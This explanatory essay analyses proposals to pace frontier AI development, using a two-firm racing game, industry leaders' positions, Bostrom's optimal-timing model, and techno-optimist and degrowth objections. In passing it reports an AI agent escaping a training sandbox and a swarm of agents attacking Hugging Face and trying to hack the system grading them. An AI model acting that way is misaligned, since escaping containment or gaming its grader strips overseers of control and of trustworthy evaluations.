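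Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each decides whether to race or slow down for the next year. If both choose the same speed, they split the market equally. If only one races, it takes $80 billion and leaves $20 billion to the other. Racing also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would wipe out the earnings of both. Its chance is 10 percent if both firms slow down, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both do. Multiplying each firm's share by the chance of avoiding disaster gives its expected earnings, in billions of dollars:

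| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 45, B 45 | A 16, B 64 |
| A races | A 64, B 16 | A 35, B 35 |

If firm B slows down, firm A earns 64 by racing and 45 by slowing. If B races, A earns 35 by racing and 16 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and earn 35 each, although both would prefer the 45 they would each earn if both slowed down. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or greedy, and neither can fix it alone, because slowing down while the other races would cut its earnings from 35 to 16.

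A promise to slow down does not help if each firm can break it in secret. If evaluators work inside both firms and catch a secret race with probability *p*, early enough for the other firm to start racing too, a firm that cheats earns 35 if caught and 64 if not. Its expected earnings are 35*p* + 64(1 − *p*), or 64 − 29*p*. When *p* is greater than 19/29, this is less than the 45 that an honest firm earns, so the evaluators have to catch about two cheats in three to make honesty the better choice.

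Penalties lower that requirement. With a fine of $30 billion for a firm caught racing, the expected gain becomes 64 − 59*p*, and a detection rate of about one in three is enough. Amodei calls the embedded evaluators in his plan the key step for verifiability. A company that trusts the check on its rival can risk slowing down, but only if it also expects the rival to take part, because a firm that thinks the other will race anyway is better off racing too.

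The example also shows why some firms may not want a deal at all. A firm that puts the chance of disaster at zero expects $50 billion whether both firms race or both slow down, so an agreement gains it nothing and gives up the chance of $80 billion. A firm that is behind may refuse even if it accepts the risks. Suppose a joint slowdown would freeze the market at 70 percent for the leader and 30 percent for the trailing firm, whereas a race would give the trailing firm an even chance. The trailing firm would expect $27 billion from slowing and $35 billion from racing. The leader would expect $63 billion from slowing and $35 billion from racing, so it would be keen to sign.

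Unlike A and B, real companies can slow down for a few weeks without losing everything. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It plans to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security.

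How much a six-week delay matters depends on the size of a company's lead. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American labs are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead Chinese labs by no more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay could use up half its lead, and a unilateral slowdown of a year would be four times as long as the lead itself.

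### OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind

Altman's position is close to Amodei's, but he gives the government a less definite role. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman replied to the September essay by saying AI could go very badly if people lost control of it or if a few companies or governments controlled too much of it. Altman supports safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. He wrote that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be, and that no American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". According to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*, OpenAI would not wait for Congress to act.

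Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out their own plan in *People must remain in control of the future*, which they released hours after Amodei's November essay. They want the labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

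OpenAI proposes to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better prediction, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. The measure takes little computation and is hard to confuse with marketing. But a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that worry people most, because training a model to use tools or pursue long tasks can make it far more useful, and more dangerous, without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

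The bigger gap is enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the November proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal resembles the two-firm example with a promise but no evaluators. It would be unfair to conclude from this one proposal that OpenAI rejects legal controls, since it had asked Congress for mandatory rules in September and had accepted embedded evaluators.

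Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells access to its models, and the two companies have similar interests. Both lose revenue from a delay and suffer if a rival uses the time to overtake them. An agreement that held everyone back would remove much of the risk of being overtaken. Altman and Brockman make this argument, saying that cautious labs need shared rules so that others do not leave them behind. They also praise competition for giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, which is a reason to prefer limits that still let several companies compete near the frontier.

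Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Musk had also signed the 2023 pause letter, then announced xAI a few months later. People who doubt his motives think he wants the leading companies to slow down so that he can catch up. A less suspicious reading is that he accepted the danger, saw that no pause was coming and decided to compete. In the two-firm example, a sincere person would behave the same way, so his record cannot show which reading is right.

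According to Parekh, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also agreed with the essay within hours. Agreeing with an essay is a small commitment, and Google has not matched Anthropic's detailed proposals. Google earns most of its money from advertising, rents out computing power and designs its own AI chips, so a few months without a new frontier model would hurt it less than they would hurt a company that sells little else. But a required wait before using AI to improve AI would restrict Google more than most companies, because it has so much computing power.

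### Why Meta and Nvidia object

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reported that he is more optimistic about AI's future than Amodei, and that some executives resent the suggestion that their companies cannot ensure safety on their own. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have largely dismissed the claim that AI could threaten human existence.

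If they are right about that, their conclusion is reasonable. A slowdown would then delay useful products and medical advances to prevent something that was never going to happen. Evidence about the danger might change Zuckerberg's mind, but explaining the prisoner's dilemma would not, because he does not expect the disaster that makes joint racing worse than joint restraint. Meta's chief scientist apparently finds the danger serious enough to want the option of slowing down, which suggests that there is disagreement within Meta as well as between Meta and its rivals.

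Meta also has a commercial reason to oppose a pause. It earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on its social networks, and it trails Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier. It has spent heavily to catch up, and a general freeze would leave it behind despite that spending. But a threshold that stopped only the most capable models would hold back the leaders first and give Meta time to close the gap. So Meta's commercial interest better explains opposition to a pause on all training than opposition to Amodei's particular plan.

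At a White House lunch on 29 September, Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of safety principles that Zuckerberg had drafted and Huang had helped promote. Huang accepts such voluntary principles but wants no new AI laws.

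Nvidia sells chips to all the leading labs. Labs that fear falling behind buy more of them, so Nvidia profits from the race whoever wins. A joint slowdown would save the labs money but reduce Nvidia's sales. Investors well beyond Nvidia also have reason to worry, since Axios estimated that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

The type of limit matters a great deal to this disagreement. In September Amodei considered two ways of pacing frontier AI development: capping the compute used for capabilities research, or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh observes that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas a capability threshold would not. Nvidia could still sell chips for safety testing and for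 running existing models. Huang might therefore tolerate a capability threshold even if he would fight a compute cap, although he has given no sign of this.

Amodei also wants tighter controls on the export of AI chips to China, to preserve the American lead while negotiations go on. This demand leaves less room for compromise, because Nvidia would lose customers in a very large market. Amodei and Huang have argued over China and open-source AI all year, so their disagreement about pacing is partly an older one about whom Nvidia may sell to.

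Huang may still be sincere. Someone who thinks AI is safe and hugely beneficial has good reason to go into the chip business, and years of running one may make the optimistic view more convincing. The same is true of Amodei, who founded a company on the idea that careful developers can make AI safe and now believes that they can. Knowing someone's interests can help an observer decide where to check an argument more carefully, but not whether the argument is wrong.

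### Do the leaders want to protect their lead?

Critics of the pacing proposals often suspect regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. A large firm might, for example, support an expensive licence because newcomers cannot afford it. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation before over its support for regulation.

The suspicion has some basis. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was winning the race, as Karpf pointed out. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that competition among unrestrained companies is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and especially to letting Amodei set the pace. Amodei had also promised that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United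 States’ lead in AI". In the version of the two-firm example where a slowdown freezes market shares, the leader is the one that gains.

Investors did not seem alarmed by the November proposals either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Shareholders may have expected the rules to hurt rivals more than Anthropic, welcomed better security, or thought a six-week delay was trivial, but one morning's trading is not enough to tell which.

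The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied that regulatory capture is a poor explanation, and the proposals mostly support him. Capture usually puts the burden on newcomers, as when a city limits taxi licences and so protects the existing owners. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up with a weaker model could keep training without a waiting period or resident evaluators until it had nearly caught up, while Anthropic would face both from the first day.

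Amodei also asks for several things that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, he does not want compliance to protect AI companies from lawsuits, and he would let an agency block their internal training runs. An industry trying to write its own rules would more likely ask for one mild federal law that overrode state laws and limited its liability.

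The pattern of support also fits the theory poorly. OpenAI called for slower development while Anthropic was ahead of it, so it cannot have been trying to freeze the current order. Musk's company has even less of a lead to protect. Nvidia dominates its market more thoroughly than any AI lab does and would be well placed to shape new rules, yet Huang wants none. The theory would explain little if it assigned each company a separate selfish motive, because it could then account for any position equally well.

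Capture could still come later, when officials turn the principles into detailed rules. An agency has to decide how to test a model and which safeguards are adequate, and it would probably learn much of this from the most experienced companies. If the approved methods were Anthropic's, a competitor with a different but equally safe approach might wait months for permission. A company approaching the frontier for the first time would face the full cost of testing just as it became a serious rival. Amodei's good intentions would not solve these problems, but legislators could reduce them by paying for independent testers and publishing the criteria.

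The accusation of self-interest fits the export controls better than the rest of Amodei's plan. Keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies would slow Anthropic's foreign competitors while Anthropic continued to buy as many as it could afford. Of all his proposals, this one would burden Anthropic least and is the most likely to provoke China. Amodei says he supports the controls because authoritarian governments must not get powerful AI first, and many people with no commercial interest in AI agree with him.

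## Why do techno-optimists oppose an international control regime?

Techno-optimists would oppose a global pause even if it cost companies nothing, because they believe that faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that governments should rarely restrain it. They would therefore object more to a control regime that worked than to one that failed. The two best known, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, are venture capitalists with large investments in technology, and Andreessen's firm also funds political committees that oppose strict AI rules. But some philosophers and AI researchers make some of the same arguments, which have to be judged on their merits.

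*Techno-Optimism*, by the philosopher John Danaher, describes a family of views with weak and strong forms. Amodei holds a fairly weak one. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, but he still wants to slow AI development.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen endorsed accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. 404 Media pointed out that he had put "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, in his Twitter handle. Members of this online movement call their opponents "decels". Andreessen and Ben Horowitz discussed the manifesto on a 2023 podcast,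 *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, which their firm republished on 1 January 2026.

Techno-optimists make four main arguments against a control regime: delay costs lives and wealth, regulation can stop a technology for decades, a pause would make AI more dangerous, and a body able to stop AI everywhere could stop anything. These arguments rest on different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

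### What would a year of delay cost?

Andreessen claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder". This counts against a pause only if more capable AI would prevent deaths that existing AI cannot, a pause would delay that AI, and the delay would cause more deaths than it prevents. Many supporters of a pause would grant the first two premises. Judging the third is partly a matter of estimating and comparing the two death tolls.

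About 60 million people die each year out of a world population of about 8 billion, which is 0.75 percent. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. The extra year of safety work would therefore have to lower that chance by more than 0.75 points for the delay to save more lives than it lost.

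That figure moves a long way under different assumptions about how many deaths AI would prevent and whose lives count:

| Deaths AI would prevent | Whose lives count | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | People now alive | 0.75 percentage points |
| One in ten | People now alive | 0.075 points |
| All | People now alive and 80 billion future people | 0.07 points |
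| One in ten | People now alive and 80 billion future people | 0.007 points |

At today's birth rate, 80 billion people would be born over about six centuries. Anyone who expects humanity to last much longer than that will favour a one-year delay for almost any gain in safety.

The table also counts every life equally, regardless of how many years the person has left. If AI cured some diseases but did not stop ageing, the people it saved would mostly be old and might gain ten years each, whereas the average person would lose about forty years in an extinction. Counting years instead of lives would divide each break-even figure by four. So Andreessen's argument is strong only if AI would stop or nearly stop ageing and if future generations count for little.

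Marc Andreessen mentions car crashes, pandemics and "wartime friendly fire" as causes of death that AI could fix. Car crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 2 percent of all deaths, and preventing them probably does not require superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty would also still allow self-driving cars and medical research. A techno-optimist can reply that specialised systems have benefited a lot from general AI research and that a cure for ageing may need much more capable AI. That argument is plausible, but it is weaker than the claim that any slowdown kills people.

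Andreessen makes a similar argument about wealth. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces, and the rest goes to everyone else. On that estimate, the public would lose far more from a pause than AI companies would. If AI doubled the world's economic growth from 3 to 6 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave the world almost 3 percent poorer in every later year than it would have been without the delay, or roughly $3 trillion a year at today's output. This is a large loss, but the world could recover from it, unlike extinction.

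### Bostrom's case for haste and a short pause

The most careful version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a world without superintelligence is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will.

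Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

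The 97 percent figure is easy to misuse, because hardly anyone who wants a pause is asking for superintelligence never to exist. For them the relevant question is how long to wait, and Bostrom has a formula for that:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

Here *t* is the best waiting time in years, *p* is the risk of extinction from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, *m* is today's yearly death rate and *n* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. If the formula gives zero or less, launching immediately is best. A long wait makes sense when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate speed. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying.

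Much depends on *m*, the yearly death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 percent, because a constant yearly risk of 1 in 40 gives an average of 40 more years of life. But only 0.75 percent of people die each year, since most of the world is fairly young and most deaths come late in life. His model therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay more than threefold. Suppose the initial risk is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula then gives a wait of about eight months with a death rate of 2.5 percent, and more than eleven years with 0.75 percent. The lower rate is too low for such a long wait, because the people now alive will age, so the right answer is somewhere in between. Even so, someone who accepts everything else in Bostrom's model could use it to defend a pause of several years.

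Bostrom also considers only people who already exist. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he said he had left out future generations to keep the paper short, and that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Including future people could reverse the conclusion, as the table above shows.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so an earlier launch is in their interest. This is uncomfortable for supporters of a pause, whatever numbers they assume. A healthy 30-year-old who votes for a ten-year delay is asking a 75-year-old cancer patient to bear most of the burden. Many such patients would want a safe world for their grandchildren, but Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents and grandparents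 to live.

Bostrom supports some pauses. In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up sharply once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it, then slows as they run out of easy problems. The best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### Nuclear power and rules that outlast their purpose

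Second, techno-optimists argue that regulation can stop a useful technology for decades. Voters blame regulators for accidents they allowed but rarely for benefits they prevented, because nobody can point to the people who would have gained. Regulators therefore tend to add rules and seldom remove them. Andreessen also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners lack the detailed knowledge people in a market have. An international body that had to decide which AI research was harmless would often have to guess.

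Nuclear power is the usual example. Andreessen calls its suppression "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" in his lifetime, and regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 plants that he says President Nixon wanted by the year 2000. Building a reactor there is still legal, but American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Air pollution from coal plants has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has. Temporary measures can also become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months. They never reopened, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023.

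Bostrom describes how a pause on AI could become permanent without anyone intending it. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might decide to wait a little longer, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. In a competitive world a rival would eventually launch first, so Bostrom worries more about indefinite delay when one international body controls the timing.

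Historians usually trace the Precautionary Principle, the rule that people should prove a new technology safe before using it, to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, especially on air pollution. Andreessen claims instead that it was invented to stop nuclear power. American utilities cancelled reactors partly because costs overran, demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast and other fuels were cheaper. France had regulators too, yet nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from very little to about three-quarters in roughly fifteen years.

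A better reply is that the two possible mistakes differ in size. A country that wrongly gives up nuclear power burns more coal, and nobody can reverse an extinction, but the country can change its mind later, even if it has lost some skills and suppliers. The argument still has some force, because a pause that lasted for centuries would also be a very large loss, but the difference suggests limiting how long a pause can last rather than rejecting all pauses. The 2023 letter asked for six months, while MIRI's draft treaty has no expiry date. A treaty that lapsed unless its members renewed it would remove part of the objection, although members who behaved like Bostrom's swimmer might keep renewing it.

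### Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

Some opponents of a pause share the fear of extinction. They argue that a pause would increase the risk, for three main reasons:

1. **Less feedback.** Engineers make complicated machines safe by building them, finding faults and fixing them. Safety researchers who could study only old models might spend years on problems that the next models would not have.
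2. **A sudden jump.** If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, companies could use all of the improvements at once when it ended.
3. **Less careful developers.** Research might move to secret labs, to armed forces with an exemption, or to countries outside the agreement.

The jump after a pause could be large. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and chips' computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, then after a two-year pause a company with an unchanged budget could train as if it had about 16 times as much computing power. After a five-year pause, the factor would be nearly 1,000. Without a pause, capabilities might have advanced just as far, but in smaller steps, and people would have had time to notice problems along the way.

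Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Fear of missing out on a strategic technology could intensify competition between states. Members of an agreement might cheat, or start a conflict by accusing each other of cheating. He thinks many of these are quite plausible, but he does not estimate how likely any of them is.

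The best answer to the point about feedback is Amodei's claim that extra time is useful now, unlike in 2023. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. For instance, the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hack the system grading them. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly.

His claim fits Bostrom's model well. If today's systems are already close enough to the dangerous ones, safety research has entered its most productive period, and a short pause is worth more now than at almost any other time. The arithmetic also fits his claim. If the risk is 10 percent and one year of work removes a quarter of it, the year saves 200 million lives on average, more than three times the 60 million that could be lost to the delay.

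But next year's models may be more useful to study than this year's, in which case the objection applies again. Whether it succeeds depends on how much researchers can still learn from the models they already have. Amodei thinks they can learn a lot, but as the head of a company that wants to keep training models, he asks for slower progress rather than a halt, so researchers would still get new models to study, but less often.

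Supporters of a strict treaty can answer the other two points by proposing worldwide scope and limits on research, as MIRI's draft does. If these measures worked, unused improvements would not build up and labs would have no unregulated country to move to, but the control regime would have to be much more powerful.

### A power that could stop anything

Peter Thiel objects to the power that an international control regime would hold. He co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and since 2025 he has presented the argument in lectures on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. In a 2024 interview that Seen & Unseen quotes, he predicted that such a figure would come to power by "talking about Armageddon all the time", with "peace and safety" as his slogan. He referred to *One World or None*, a 1946 film which argued that only a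 union of all nations could prevent atomic war, but he sees such a union as the greater danger.

He has since applied this to AI. In recordings of his September 2025 San Francisco lectures quoted by SpaceDaily, he called the modern Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Reason (2025) reports that he called people like the climate activist Greta Thunberg, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Bostrom published a case for building superintelligence quickly five months after the lectures.

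Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe developed the idea in the religious magazine First Things. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, the two men argue that climate activists and AI safety researchers mean well and do not knowingly serve evil, but that the treaties and AI moratoria they ask for would give a future tyrant the institutions he needs.

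The argument does not depend on the theology. Frightened people will trade freedom for safety, and a danger that crosses borders seems to require an authority that does too. An authority that could inspect every large computer and punish every government would have no rival state to restrain it, and its opponents would have nowhere to flee. If it became tyrannical, it might last for ever. Andreessen has a similar worry, and his list of enemies includes the "Universal and Homogeneous State", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Alexandre Kojève. Bostrom also concedes that enforcing a global ban could eventually lead to some form of worldwide totalitarianism.

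Thiel cites the "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture," which makes it hard to hide money, as evidence that a world state is already forming. This is an odd example, because governments built those rules over decades without merging into one state, and tax havens still exist. The 1946 film is also weak support for his argument. The world has since had neither a single government nor a nuclear war, and governments have instead agreed on narrower treaties and inspections.

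The danger of tyranny depends on how long the pause lasts. During a short pause, inspectors could monitor only a limited number of large data centres. During a long one, smaller computers would become capable of dangerous training, so governments would need either the research bans that MIRI proposes or inspections in far more places. MIRI's draft splits control between two rival governments, each with a veto, which gives some protection against a single tyrant. It protects other countries less, because members could attack facilities in states that had never signed.

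If a pause lowered the chance of extinction by three percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent global dictatorship by two, someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would narrowly accept it. Someone who thought dictatorship twice as bad would refuse. Thiel seems to fear dictatorship more than extinction. Nobody has good estimates of how much a pause would change either risk, and the people who worry most about one tend to say little about the other.

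Thiel's recent statements make it hard to think of any AI regulation he would accept, because they imply that Western rules would help China and global rules would help the Antichrist. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that at the Aspen Ideas Festival in the summer of 2026, he argued that Pope Leo XIV, who wants governments to regulate AI, was unwittingly acting as a "Chinese communist agent". In Nashville that autumn, he said the pope and Barack Obama were using AI's unpopularity to boost their own popularity. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) notes that his position increasingly separates him from the people building AI, since Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call to slow down.

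Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir benefits from weak oversight of surveillance. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that a tyrant could make good use of Palantir's technology. This is a fair complaint about Thiel's consistency, but he could still be right that a world authority would be dangerous. A more serious problem is that, as Lichtenberg argues, nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with someone who thinks its supporters are helping the Antichrist.

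### Techno-optimists who would accept limits

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with Andreessen about most technology but not about AI. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued that it matters which technologies advance as well as how fast, because some make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them. He proposed speeding up the protective kind, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and called this defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He hopes a well-defended world could survive dangerous AI without a powerful government watching everyone.

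Buterin doubts that defence alone will be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later*, from January 2025, he preferred to start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would support the means to cut available computing power worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. By the earlier calculation, such a pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by up to 1.5 percentage points to be justified, even if AI would otherwise have ended all deaths.

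He also suggested enforcing it with a component in each industrial AI chip that would let the chip run only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. Consumer devices would be exempt. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not use the system to shut down one country or company while sparing another. This answers part of Thiel's objection, because a switch that stops all the chips at once is of little use for persecuting a particular target. However, any of the bodies willing to use the switch could still make a very powerful threat.

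Bostrom would be most comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions. This would need no new authority and would end automatically when a competitor caught up, but he puts current leads at only a few months. He thinks that if American and Chinese developers were level, their governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Andreessen's manifesto is incompatible with both arrangements, and Thiel would presumably see Buterin's three international bodies as what he has been warning about.

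## Why might degrowth advocates, who want less technology, oppose it too?

Degrowth is a movement for a planned, democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. Its supporters might oppose a treaty like MIRI's, even though they reject nearly everything in Andreessen's manifesto and seem like natural allies of anyone who wants to halt AI training. The treaty would leave most of what they object to in place and would rely on institutions that many of them distrust. Degrowth writers have said little about AI treaties and rarely oppose them explicitly, so these reasons are mostly inferred from their views on growth, technology and power.

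### A movement divided over technology

Degrowth is one of several post-growth ideas. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists post-growth scholars' three main reasons why rich countries should not pursue GDP growth: economic activity uses up energy and materials, extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway. The claim about energy and materials is heavily disputed, since several rich countries have cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew. Degrowth scholars reply that the cuts are far too slow.

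The degrowth movement has never agreed on technology. Guenot and Vetter (2022), in *Digital technologies*, found surprisingly little degrowth writing on the subject and no shared vision. Serge Latouche, a French economist and one of the movement's founding thinkers, is among the more restrictive. In *Farewell to Growth* he proposed a moratorium on technoscientific innovation, which would stop far more than AI training, so that society could take stock of what it has and redirect research towards new aims. Gilbert, in *Dark Degrowth*, thinks people should consider a "luddite revival", named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s.

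Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist and one of the movement's best-known authors, accepts technical change and wants better efficiency. In *Less Is More*, he objects that companies in a growing economy use the savings to produce more, which economists call the rebound effect. If new chips halve the electricity an AI system needs to answer a question, and the price falls so that people ask three times as many questions, total electricity use rises by half. Hickel would limit the total, and engineers could keep inventing within that limit.

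Latouche's moratorium seems to be the minority position. O'Neill and colleagues list the eight policies that degrowth papers propose most often, and none of them would halt a technology. The eight include a basic income, shorter working hours and declining caps on resource use.

Both camps borrow from the social critic Ivan Illich, who in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) called a tool convivial if people can control it themselves and it makes them more independent. A bicycle is convivial because its owner can learn to ride and repair it in a few weekends. Industrial tools make people dependent, and some become what he called radical monopolies. Cars, for example, become one when a city's homes, shops and jobs are spread along motorways, because even people who hate driving then need a car.

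Andrea Vetter later turned this idea into a checklist for judging any technology. The criteria are whether it brings people together, whether anyone can afford, understand and build it, whether users can adapt and repair it, how it affects living things, and whether it suits local conditions. A frontier model in a company's data centre does badly on most of these criteria, while a small open model on a public library's computer does better. But the checklist is mainly about control and dependence, and a model that scored well could still be dangerous. A treaty that put foreign inspectors in the company's data centre would not make the model more convivial.

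### What twenty degrowth supporters feared

Pansera, Ehlers and Kerschner ran a 90-minute workshop at a degrowth conference in Malmö in August 2018 and described it in *Unlocking wise digital techno-futures* (2019). Twenty people chose to take part. In three groups, they spent an hour imagining two versions of the year 2068, one in which society had used digital technology wisely and one in which it had not. The organisers rearranged the discussion and added arguments from the literature before publishing it as a dialogue. The dialogue helps show the range of fears in the movement, but not how common each one is.

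Participants worried most about becoming disconnected from nature and from one another. They also imagined algorithms rationing scarce resources for the benefit of a wealthy few. One said automated decision-making "basically means that there is no decision-making". Another pointed to China's plans for a social credit system, and an organiser thought digital technology could speed up the creation of "market-based authoritarian regimes".

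A second organiser recalled an earlier sustainability workshop where someone had favoured trapping people in video games to stop them travelling and overconsuming. The organiser called this "a sort of eco-fascist matrix", even though it would reduce consumption. This suggests that people in the movement care about who imposes a limit as well as about its effect.

They hoped for futures in which people could repair and modify their own devices, share designs freely, and refuse digital technology without being shut out of society. One participant proposed "slow computing" as a slogan and recalled that Illich had wanted to limit all transport to the speed of a bicycle. An organiser objected that "slow doesn't necessarily mean equal and just".

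Pansera and colleagues summarise one of the fears as "authoritarian governance of technologies and life itself". The participants were talking about companies and governments that use digital technology to control people. They did not discuss inspectors who stop others from building it, so the quote doesn't show that they would oppose an AI treaty. Someone who fears being controlled through technology might also fear the inspectors, or might welcome them as protection. The organisers also admit that nobody knows whether the democratic deliberation they favour can work across a region, let alone the whole world, as a global pause would need.

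### The "economic alignment problem"

Daniel O'Neill, an ecological economist at the University of Barcelona, and his four co-authors take advanced AI much more seriously than most degrowth writers have. They argue that the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, is also an economic one. Companies in an arms race develop AI for profit, in economies whose goal is endless growth, so the systems are unlikely to serve human wellbeing. If the same economy produced AI as capable as people, they write, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal".

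They add that there is little time, because the length of the tasks AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months. If this continued, models would be over 1,000 times as capable within six years, though O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not hold for real-world work.

They also compared estimates from 2013 and 2023 of how exposed 417 occupations were to automation. In the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs tended to be those that people found least satisfying. By 2023 that pattern had weakened or even reversed, and teachers and therapists were among those at risk. A pause on training new models would not protect these workers from existing ones.

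The argument is weakest where it infers the AI's goal from the economy's goal. Companies train models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, not to raise GDP, and a model could go wrong at any of these under any economic system. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built the unsafe reactor at Chernobyl. A more modest version of the argument, that competition for profit makes companies take risks they would otherwise avoid, is convincing. *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed, makes much the same point about competitive pressure.

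O'Neill and colleagues would replace optimising with satisficing, which means getting enough of several things instead of as much as possible of one. They think an AI told to meet everyone's needs within ecological limits would be less likely to get out of control than one told to maximise GDP. They may be right, but an AI with a limited goal could still take extreme actions. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that an AI with a fixed quota of paperclips could keep seizing resources to become more certain that it had met the quota.

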